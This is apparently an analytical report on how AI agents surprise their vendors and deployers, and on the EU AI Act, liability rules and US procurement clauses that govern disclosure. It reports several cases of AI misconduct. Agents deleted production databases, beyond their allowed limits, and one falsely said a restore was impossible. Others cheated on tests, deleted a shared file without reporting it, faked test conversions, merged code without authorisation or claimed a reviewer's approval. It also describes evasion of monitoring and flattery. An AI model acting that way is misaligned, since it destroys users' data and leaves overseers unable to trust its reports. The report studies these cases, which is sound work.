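The change would probably make little difference under the EU AI Act, because an ordinary refund agent is not high-risk with or without the approval step. If an insurer made the same change to an agent that helps decide who gets life insurance, the insurer could breach the Act's human oversight rules once they apply.

A file stating that the agent "cannot pay out money" would have been wrong since January, because the agent already needed access to the payment system to carry out refunds an employee had approved. Only the approval step prevented it from paying a drafted refund on its own, and the December change removed that step.

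Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers start with an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, the systems it connects to, its data flows, and the people it affects. This would help, but the shop's inventory would list "issues refunds" both before and after December. It would also have to record who must approve each action, and someone at the shop would have to update it whenever a manager changed a setting, since the provider can't do that for its customers.

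### A token with hidden powers

The refund agent's new freedom was at least visible on a settings page. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a car rental software company. The agent had a power that the company says it did not know about. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the side of the founder, Jer Crane. PocketOS had bought the agent, Cursor, which was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with the hosting company Railway.

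The agent deleted the data with an access token, a kind of password for programs. According to Crane, PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses. He writes that "we had no idea" it could also delete data, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known.

Railway's account largely supports Crane. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the company's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the token had the widest access Railway offers. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all, but Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed and that the process for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". If Abdelwahab is right, PocketOS could have found a safer option, which would matter to a court deciding whether it had been careless. Neither account suggests that PocketOS knew what the token could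 do.

A person who deleted a storage volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same command directly to Railway's systems, the deletion took effect at once. This difference was also easy to miss, and an employee who had only used the website would have underestimated the damage an agent's mistake could do. Railway has since recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay for programs too. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* quotes Crane's April 27 announcement of the recovery. Before the recovery, PocketOS had been working from a three-month-old backup.

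PocketOS had reason to think its agent would ask before doing anything drastic. Its project rules prohibited destructive commands unless a user requested them, and Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that can stop such commands. That would put the agent at level 4 for dangerous actions. But a written rule only influences what the model does. A token with limited permissions would have made the deletion impossible. The agent was in effect at level 5 for anything its token allowed.

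Both writers have a stake in how people see the incident. Crane blames Cursor and Railway and had contacted lawyers, while Abdelwahab was defending his employer's product and promoting its newer tools. The facts about the token and the missing delay are the most reliable part, because Railway admits them against its own interest. The "confession" in Crane's title is a list of the rules the agent had violated, which it produced when he asked why it had deleted the data. This is much weaker evidence, because a language model's explanation of an action can be plausible without giving the actual cause.

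There are few good public accounts of agents with powers their owners did not know about. Better-known cases often involve an agent that ignored an instruction. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts how an agent from the company Replit deleted the database of a user, Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to touch anything. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version, but he did so and got his data back.

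Crane also describes a December 2025 case in which a safety setting failed. Cursor's plan mode is supposed to stop the agent from changing anything until the user approves. One user's agent deleted files and shut down running programs anyway, and a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a "critical bug" in how the software enforced the mode. A compliance officer who had checked that user's settings would have found plan mode switched on.

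## Why can a system surprise even its vendor?

Cursor presumably did not know about the bug in its plan mode until users ran into it. Any software company can miss a bug like this. Vendors of products built on language models can also be wrong about their products because the model can do things that nobody trained or tested it for, because models sold for the same job behave very differently, and because the product keeps changing after the sale.

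### Abilities that nobody planned

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Its developer chooses the text and the size of the model, but not the abilities it will learn. The developer has to discover those by testing the model, and can't test for an ability that nobody has thought of.

Researchers have disagreed about whether such abilities appear without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones, and listed 137 examples. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, gives three-digit addition as a striking case. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside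 a model) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such sudden jumps in ability came from how answers were scored. Suppose a five-digit answer counts as right only if every digit is correct. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). At 70% accuracy per digit, this rises to 17%, and at 90%, to 59%. The model improves steadily at digits, but its score on whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, the sudden jumps in arithmetic largely disappeared.

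Berti and his co-authors are not convinced that all-or-nothing scoring explains the sudden jumps in models' abilities. They object that partial credit treats 2724 as a small error when the right answer is 9724, because only one digit is wrong, although the answer is off by 7,000. They also cite a 2024 study by Du and colleagues in which jumps on two standard exams for language models remained under smoother measures. However, Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp jump on any of them.

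Zhao and colleagues, in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, varying the random starting point, on tasks such as counting. Near the size where the breakthrough happened, the models split into those that had learned the task and those that had not, and the chance that a model had learned it rose smoothly with size. The experiments used toy models and partly retrained small ones, because training hundreds of large models would cost too much. If the result holds for large models, a developer could train the same design twice and get an ability in only one of the two models, so tests of one would be a poor guide to the other.

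The dispute matters less to a vendor than it might seem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested and notes that underlying measures, such as the probability a model gives to each piece of text, improve predictably. But seeing that steady improvement requires several sizes of the same model and access to those probabilities. The model developer has both, while a company that rents one finished model often has neither. The vendor's customers also judge whole answers, so a refund agent that gets nine digits of a ten-digit account number right still fails, because the customer isn't paid.

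### How an ability turns up after release

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell point out in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that researchers also call an ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model to have it, whether or not it appeared suddenly. This second meaning matters more for compliance, because a model that gradually got better at guessing people's ages from their CVs would still surprise a vendor that never measured this ability.

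A model's ability can stay hidden until somebody words a request differently. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model continues, so it can solve problems that it would get wrong if it answered directly. The model itself does not change. Wei and colleagues found that this method beat ordinary prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, so a developer that had tried it on a small model could reasonably have concluded that it was useless.

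Worked examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. According to Berti and colleagues, a 2023 study found that four families of models, when given no examples, did little better than guessing on 20 of 22 tasks. Newer models need much less help, as Berti and colleagues acknowledge, so the result is a poor guide to what they can do now. But it shows that a test with one style of prompt could easily have missed what the same models did with another.

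Tools also give a system abilities that the model lacks on its own. A model that makes mistakes in long sums can write a short program and run it, and a model that has no information about a customer can search the customer's emails. If the developer tested the model alone and the vendor tested the product with two tools, neither has tested the system the deployer creates by connecting a third.

A better prompt can also spread faster than a software update. If somebody posts one online, by the next morning employees at hundreds of firms could be using their office assistant for something its vendor has never tried. In the earlier example of the manager who pastes forty CVs into a ticket summarizer, the tool had the ability to rank them from the first day. When a vendor says its product "cannot" do something, the buyer should ask whether a technical barrier prevents it or whether the product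 just didn't do it in the vendor's tests.

### The same job, a different model

A vendor may know what its product can do without knowing what it will do when nobody is watching. That behavior depends heavily on which model the vendor has chosen. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on a task. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

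The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. The score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. These are five of the results. The first four come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the last comes from Faisal's report.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
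| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the difference between the two OpenAI models means little, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. The spread among Google's models matters most to a buyer. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the 30 agents in their index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A vendor that tells customers only that its product "uses Gemini" has not told them whether its model cheated in one run out of twelve or in five out of eight.

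Vendors can easily miss this when they choose a model. An agent that cheats this way will pass any test that checks only the result, such as whether it freed up the storage space. On such a test, a cheaper model that cheats might even score higher than an honest one that sometimes reports that it cannot finish.

These figures measure how often agents cheat in scenarios that researchers at Gray Swan wrote to test for cheating, not how often they cheat in ordinary work. Each scenario counts equally, however rarely the situation comes up in an office. Suppose a firm gives its agent 10,000 tasks a year and one in a hundred offers a tempting shortcut. At the tracker's rates, an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat about 63 times a year, or in 0.6% of all its tasks, and one running on GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about once. The one in a hundred is invented, and to use the tracker's figures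 a firm would need to know how often its own tasks offer such shortcuts. The vendor's instructions and the customer's permissions can also change how an agent behaves, and some models behave differently when they recognize a test.

Evidence from real work is scarcer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research lab Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent overselling its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. Some agents merged code into the main version of a program without authorization, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

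These numbers are not comparable with Gray Swan's, because the models, tasks and definitions differ. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or breaks an explicit rule. Another AI model checks the agent's record for such cases and may miss some, so AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its rates as lower bounds. A rate of 2% is high enough to matter for a firm that has told its auditor that a person approves every software change.

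### When the product changes after the sale

Even if a vendor tests its model thoroughly, the model may soon change. The best-known early measurement of such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions in June.

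In March, 52% of the programs GPT-4 wrote ran exactly as the model returned them, but in June only 10% did. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and with those marks removed, its programs ran more often than the March ones. An update that improves a model can therefore still break a customer's process. A company whose software ran the code without removing the marks would have seen most of it fail.

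These models are long out of date, and the study compared only two versions of each, so it doesn't show how often such changes happen now. OpenAI also let business customers request a dated version, which protected those who did until the company retired that version. Customers who requested just "gpt-4" got the current version.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and was surprised to find that the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. One likely cause was that OpenAI had started training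 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them.

OpenAI announced the update, but the announcement did not mention the flattery because the company did not know about it. A vendor that used GPT-4o in a debt advice product, for example, could have passed the whole announcement on to its customers without warning them that the assistant might now endorse a bad plan. A contract requiring notice of changes would not have helped.

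A system's behavior can change without an update. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure intermittently made its Claude models' answers worse. One fault sent some requests to the wrong type of server. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic wrote that its evaluations had not captured the problems users were reporting. The model was officially the same throughout, so if a vendor had asked whether it had changed, Anthropic could have truthfully said no. Outsiders can run statistical tests to detect a swapped model, but few vendors are likely to do so unless they already suspect a problem.

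An agent's behavior can change even while the model and the servers stay the same, which Nannini and colleagues call behavioral drift. An agent that keeps notes on past jobs, or adjusts its plan after seeing how earlier steps turned out, may handle a case differently in June than in January. Suppose the refund agent stores a note that customers who mention a lawyer tend to get their money back. It may then treat polite customers worse, though nobody at the vendor or the shop has changed anything.

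Drift that the provider did not plan for may count as a substantial modification under the EU AI Act. According to Nannini and colleagues, as of early 2026 the AI Office, the EU body that helps enforce the Act, had published no guidance on when an agent's drift counts as one.

### A year between reviews

Many organizations review their important software once a year. The faster models improve, the further a review can fall behind. The research organization METR measures this improvement with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that these horizons double about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software.

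Suppose a firm reviews an agent whose horizon is two hours, and the vendor then always moves to the newest model. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the agent's horizon will be about 20 hours a year later.

| Months since the review | Time horizon | Multiple of the reviewed horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 1 |
| 3 | 3.6 hours | 1.8 |
| 6 | 6.3 hours | 3.2 |
| 9 | 11 hours | 5.7 |
| 12 | 20 hours | 10 |

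Just before the next review, the file still describes an agent that can handle a short errand, but the firm has one that can handle two and a half working days' worth of tasks. The original controls may no longer be suitable. If the firm relies on an employee checking the agent's work every evening, the agent can now do far more between checks. The reviewer may also have dismissed a risk, such as the agent getting around an access restriction, because the old model wasn't good enough at programming.

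The factor of ten depends on the doubling time, which seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of 10% either way would put yearly growth between about eightfold and thirteenfold. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The agent with a two-hour horizon might really have a horizon of 50 minutes or four and a half hours.

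Even people who follow these measurements closely, and have more information than a compliance officer writing a review, have trouble forecasting them. In January 2026, when the leading model's horizon was about five hours, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model was at about twelve hours, though that estimate was very rough, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. In November, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, so her original guess may have been closer than she feared in March.

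A tenfold longer time horizon does not mean that an agent is ten times as useful or as dangerous, and some tenfold increases are much easier to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI models than a two-minute one. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours.

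Office work may well follow a different curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models easily because a computer can check the answers. The quality of a letter to an upset customer is harder to check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark extrapolations with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. For tasks that the model completes 80% of the time, he calculates that the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. His ratios are rough because they depend on converting one index into another, but even a third of that gap would be large.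 Tenfold seems a fair estimate for a coding agent but is probably too high for a helpdesk.

We can infer even less about a narrow product from the calculation. If a vendor trains a model to read license plates and never replaces it, the model will be the same a year later, however much other models improve. A refund agent that can only look up an order and pay back its price may make better decisions with a more capable model, but it can't take any new actions. Products can look narrower than they are, though. The ticket summarizer's web page describes only one purpose, but users type into a general model, so the product gains whatever abilities that model gains.

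Reviewing every three months would cut the largest gap from tenfold to less than twofold, but would cost four times as much. Reviewing the product whenever its model changes would make more sense, if the firm can find out when it does.

### Who is to blame when nobody knew?

If one of these surprises leads to a breach, and the model developer, vendor and deployer all lacked the information that would have prevented it, none of them is liable under a rule that requires knowledge. The deployer is still liable under a strict liability rule, and its suppliers can truthfully say that they withheld nothing.

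Negligence is harder to apply, because it depends on whether anyone should have found out. The flattery in GPT-4o was easy to find, since users noticed it within days and some testers had sensed it beforehand. OpenAI did not know about it because it had not run the right test. A vendor that now puts a model into an agent without checking whether it cheats could also have found out, since a security company publishes how often models cheat. But no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed an ability that appears only with a prompting technique invented a year after release.

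The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which Nannini and colleagues list among the laws that vendors of agents must consider, makes a similar distinction. It covers software put on the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defense. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. The proof must cover the whole time the product is under the manufacturer's control, which can continue after the sale, for instance through updates. The directive would not help a rejected job applicant, because it covers harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, not discrimination.

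Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if its behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace. On that reading, once the high-risk duties apply, a provider could not defend itself by saying that the drift surprised everyone, because it should not have sold an agent it could not track. No court has ruled on this, and the argument comes from specialists in standards and compliance, who may read the requirements more strictly than judges will. This reading would put the burden on the company best placed to address the drift, though a small vendor that rents its model may be unable to trace drift that starts with the model developer.

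A deployer's best defense is to limit which records an agent reads, how much money it can pay out and which actions need approval. It can set these limits without predicting the surprise or knowing anything about the model. A court could fairly blame a deployer for skipping them, even if it excuses everyone for not foreseeing what the agent did. These limits do little against a biased ranking, because the harm is in the output the firm bought the product to get.

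## Can disclosure requirements tell buyers what they need?

A firm doesn't need to understand its software to limit what the software may do, but those limits won't show whether the software ranks job applicants fairly. The cheapest way to find out is to ask the vendor. Some vendors answer voluntarily, and a law or a very large customer sometimes forces others to.

### What vendors write voluntarily

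The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments that formed in 2023, includes more than 600 public organizations. Its standard form, the AI FactSheet, has 23 open-ended questions for vendors on topics such as what the system is for, what data trained it and how well it performs. Vendors that want to join the coalition usually have to fill in the form, and the coalition mainly checks that they have answered every question.

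Kuehnert and colleagues studied 39 completed FactSheets. Two researchers scored the answers on four topics, from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure). The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score on that topic. On training data, 22 got the lowest score and 10 got the middle one. One vendor said it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" but did not say what the images showed. When asked about their responsible AI policies, many vendors left the field blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was in progress.

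Disclosure of performance was hardly better. Of the 39 vendors, 21 gave no results, though 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy. One of the other vendors reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so buyers could not use the figures to compare products.

A single percentage can also hide what a buyer most needs to know. Suppose the vendor of the helpdesk software reports that its ranking feature agrees with experienced recruiters on 90% of applications. If the test used 900 applications from men and 100 from women, the feature could agree with recruiters on 94% of the men's applications and only 54% of the women's and still score 90% overall. An employer that relied on this figure would not know that it was about to discriminate.

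The good answers about intended use have some value because, under the EU AI Act, intended use largely determines whether a system is high-risk. But these vendors chose to join a project about openness, and the researchers recruited many of the interviewees through it. Vendors that did not join probably disclose less. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgment of what counts as substantive, though identifying a missing number takes little judgment.

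### Why vendors hold back

The coalition publishes many of the completed forms in a searchable registry, and vendors have reason to be vague because both competitors and potential customers can read their answers. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Another answered the question about performance with a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which is a reason to buy the product but does not show how often the reports are wrong. Some buyers encourage this. A finance specialist at a small city told the researchers that the programming didn't matter, only how the product solves the problem.

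Even if the form were kept out of the registry, vendors would still worry about competitors seeing it, because US public records laws can force an agency to release what a vendor has sent it. Vendors were most protective of their prompts, fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a model to a task) and internal rules of thumb. Small companies without lawyers worried most about what they might give away. Disclosing a weakness in writing also creates legal risk, because anyone who later sues over it could use the disclosure as evidence.

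Vendors that build on another company's model cannot describe training data they have never seen. Several suggested that the form offer standard answers for common models, because "everyone is using GPT".

These reasons explain some gaps better than others. A competitor could copy a prompt but would learn very little from an error rate, and a company that rents its model can still test its own product. So when a vendor gives no performance results, it more likely has not measured performance properly or does not like what it found.

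A private buyer can overcome some of this reluctance because public records laws do not cover its correspondence and it can sign a confidentiality agreement before the vendor answers. These advantages do not help an outsider, such as a rejected applicant, or give the vendor information that the model developer has not shared.

### Does a vague answer still help?

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the form is still useful, mainly as a way to start a conversation. One vendor, asked under what conditions its system performs badly, replied that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". That answer is nearly worthless, but an official could describe the city's own use and ask again. Another vendor wrote that it manages bias through mandatory human review, and an official could ask who does the reviewing and what they look at. A privacy specialist said that one vendor had answered imperfectly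 but honestly because it trusted the agency not to use the form as a "gotcha".

This is plausible, and it explains why agencies keep using a form that gives them so little information. The evidence is thin, though. The interviews show that some vendors and officials value the conversation, but the researchers did not track whether follow-up questions led to better answers. A conversation also takes time and somebody who knows what to ask. An eight-person shop buying the helpdesk software has neither, and its vendor may not reply.

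The researchers recommend that the coalition not certify products based on the form alone, and that agencies combine it with pilots, tests or independent audits. They also ask whether narrower questions would work better, citing New York City's rule on hiring tools, which specifies the calculation an auditor has to perform. A question that asks for a specific figure, such as the selection rate of women, is much harder to answer with promises about responsible AI.

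### How open the model developers are

Vendors blame some of the gaps on the companies that train the models, so what those companies publish matters. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, testing and use. The average score was 37 in the 2023 edition, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025.

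The fall from 58 to about 41 exaggerates the change, because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba and xAI. It is fairer to compare only the companies scored in both years, although the new indicators affect their scores too. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. A few companies had also stopped publishing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer disclosed how much computing power and energy its training had used.

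The rise in 2024 is more encouraging for anyone who wants to ask companies questions. That year the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on information they had already published. On average, the companies released new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Some of the secrecy must have been neglect, because the companies gave this information to academics who had no power over them.

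IBM scored 95 in 2025, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But that does little to help a buyer whose vendor uses another company's model. Nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index run on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which belong to a middle group that averaged 36. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored well above the rest, perhaps because their customers insist on answers, but there were only four such companies.

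No developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. This gap makes the published results less informative, because a model trained on the test questions can score well without being good at the task.

### What the EU AI Act makes companies hand over

The EU AI Act requires three sets of documents, each for different readers, about a high-risk system built on a general-purpose model. A general-purpose model, such as GPT, can do many kinds of task.

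| Document | Who writes it | Who gets it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | The provider of the high-risk system | Deployers | Intended purpose, accuracy, known risks, oversight measures, planned changes, maintenance, how to collect logs |
| Annex XII documentation | The model developer | Companies that build the model into their own systems | Tasks the model is meant for, acceptable uses, architecture and size, input and output formats, how to integrate it, type and origin of the training data |
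| Annex XI documentation | The model developer | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, if they ask | Most of the above, plus design choices and the reasons for them, training methods, how the developer looked for bias in the data, computing power and energy used |

For the riskiest general-purpose models, Annex XI also covers test results and attempts to make the model misbehave, but Annex XII does not list test results for any model.

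Article 13 would require vendors to answer many of the questions they left blank in the FactSheets. The helpdesk vendor would have to state how accurate the ranking is, which measure it used, and what could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, it would also have to report performance for particular groups of people and describe the data it used. A vendor could argue about what "where appropriate" covers, but it would struggle to explain why a breakdown by sex is inappropriate for a hiring tool.

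Article 13 still leaves gaps for buyers. It covers changes that the provider planned when it first assessed the system, but an unplanned change can make the instructions wrong without anyone telling the deployer. Article 20 requires a provider to warn deployers once it has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules, but this is little help if the provider hasn't noticed the problem. Article 13 also does not explicitly mention default settings, though a good description of the oversight measures would include them.

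The largest gap is that Article 13 applies only to high-risk systems. An online shop's refund agent comes without such instructions, as does a ranking feature that the vendor wrongly considers exempt. The duty starts in December 2027 for recruitment tools. The duties on model developers have applied since August 2025, but a developer that releases its model under a free and open-source license is exempt from the requirements in both annexes unless the model is among the riskiest. Companies that build on an open model can at least examine it themselves.

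### Can the builder of a hiring tool show that it complies?

A company that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model must prove that the tool meets the Act's requirements, but it receives only the shorter set of documents. Researchers at Italian universities and staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo examined this problem in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026). They broke the Act's requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for the builder. Their example is a tool that reads CVs, scores them against a job description and produces a shortlist, using an outside model that the builder has not retrained.

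They argue that to demonstrate compliance, the builder needs information that the Act only partly guarantees. The model developer can cite trade secrets to withhold it, and has far more bargaining power than most of its customers. A Code of Practice that the European Commission initiated under the Act includes a standard form for documenting a model, but signing the code is voluntary, and the form gives builders little beyond what Annex XII already requires.

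The paper's own examples suggest that the builder can still show compliance, since many of them require no access to the inside of the model. The builder can invent applicants who differ only in sex or native language and compare their scores. It can also remove one detail from a CV and score it again. If an application scores 62 with a two-year career gap and 71 without it, the gap lowers the score by nine points, whatever the model's training data contained. After release, the builder can record scores and set an alarm for when one group starts to fall behind.

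The Act's rules on data are also less of an obstacle than they first appear. The builder in the example does no training, so the checklist applies those rules to its test data, which the builder chooses.

Article 53 also requires more than the information listed in Annex XII, which it treats as a minimum. The model developer's documentation must give builders a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to comply with the Act. A builder that needs test results for either purpose can argue that it is entitled to them, but the article also protects trade secrets, and no court has decided how to balance the two.

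The builder still can't rule out that its test CVs were in the training data, which would make its results look better than they should. It usually can't explain why the model penalizes a career gap, so it may struggle to fix the problem or justify the scoring to an applicant. Its test results apply only to the model as it was on the day of the test. The paper therefore recommends version control and monitoring, but neither would help a builder prove that next month's model will behave the same way.

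The claim that builders cannot show compliance goes further than the evidence. A builder can show how its tool behaves in tests but has trouble explaining that behavior or guaranteeing that it will last. Punzi and colleagues leave trials of their 488-question checklist to later work, so nobody knows how many questions a typical builder would have to leave blank. That number will also depend on the Act's technical standards, most of which do not exist yet.

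Article 25 offers another way to get the missing information, by requiring the builder and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the builder needs. The AI Office may publish model terms for these agreements but had not done so when the paper appeared in November 2026. A bank may be able to negotiate good terms with a model developer, but a start-up that pays by credit card will get the standard contract.

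Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that AI agents widen the existing information gaps between the model developer, the system provider and the deployer, and that disclosure duties can't fully solve a problem caused by dividing responsibility among so many companies. If a harmful action results from how the model, the vendor's tools and the customer's permissions combine, each company could describe its own part accurately and the buyer would still not know about the risk.

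### The US government as a customer

A buyer that spends enough can write its own disclosure rules. The US federal government has tried to do this through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. OMB's memorandum M-25-22, from April 2025, covers how agencies buy AI. Among other things, it asks them to have vendors give notice before adding new AI features to a product already in use, which is the kind of notice the helpdesk firm needed.

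Memorandum M-26-04 followed in December 2025, implementing a presidential order against ideological bias in large language models. Agencies that buy one must get at least the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, user guidance and a way for users to report bad output. They can ask for more, including bias test results, but should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). The memorandum serves the order's political aim, so a vendor could meet the minimum without stating what the product can do by itself.

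Both memoranda instruct agencies, so they affect a vendor only once an agency puts their requirements into a contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the whole government uses, has drafted a standard clause for buying AI. The first draft dates from January 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), took its definition of American AI from M-25-22.

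The clause, originally a proposal, took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. The formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments, is still to come, so the text could change again.

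The final clause requires less disclosure in one respect than GSA first proposed. The March draft would have required contractors to identify any AI system they used in performing a contract, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The final version covers only AI that the government itself is buying. A consultant who uses a private chatbot to draft a report for an agency does not normally have to disclose this under the clause, so the agency may not know that AI was involved.

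Vendors won other concessions. The June draft exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). In August, the Professional Services Council, an association of government contractors, objected that it was unworkable to make contractors pass their duties on to the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download (PSC 2026). The objection is reasonable because a company that downloads a free model often has no contract with its developer. GSA then limited this requirement to subcontractors that handle government data, which excludes developers that only post a model online.

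The clause could also help buyers configure the AI. If meeting the clause's requirements depends on a customer's settings, the contractor must supply guidance, documentation and the technical means to configure them, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley.

### Seven days' notice

The part of the clause most useful to other buyers gives a contractor seven calendar days to report a material change that makes the model's output more biased, less truthful or otherwise worse, or that weakens its guardrails. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what negative effects the contractor found, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post that goes through the clause paragraph by paragraph.

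The seven-day notice period starts when the contractor identifies the change. OpenAI discovered only after release that its GPT-4o update was too flattering, and began to withdraw it three days later. A contractor in that position could send its notice after the episode was over and still be on time. If the contractor never noticed the flattery, it would not have to send a notice.

The duty also applies only to changes for the worse. A new ranking feature that works well does not make the output less truthful or weaken a guardrail, but it can create new legal duties for the buyer. The duty likewise does not cover a model that becomes better at programming and can therefore get around a restriction that used to hold. M-25-22's request for notice of new features fills part of this gap, but a model may improve without adding a feature that a vendor would think to announce.

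When a contractor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. This gives the government time to run last month's cases through the new model and compare the results. But many contractors do not control when a model is retired. If the model's developer retires it, the contractor must tell the government within five business days and do its best to provide the replacement as soon as it is available.

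Zava reports that on September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on November 30, 61 days later. A contractor that took all five business days to tell its customer would have done so on October 7, leaving 54 days. That is enough time for a 30-day comparison if the contractor can get its product running on the new model within about three weeks.

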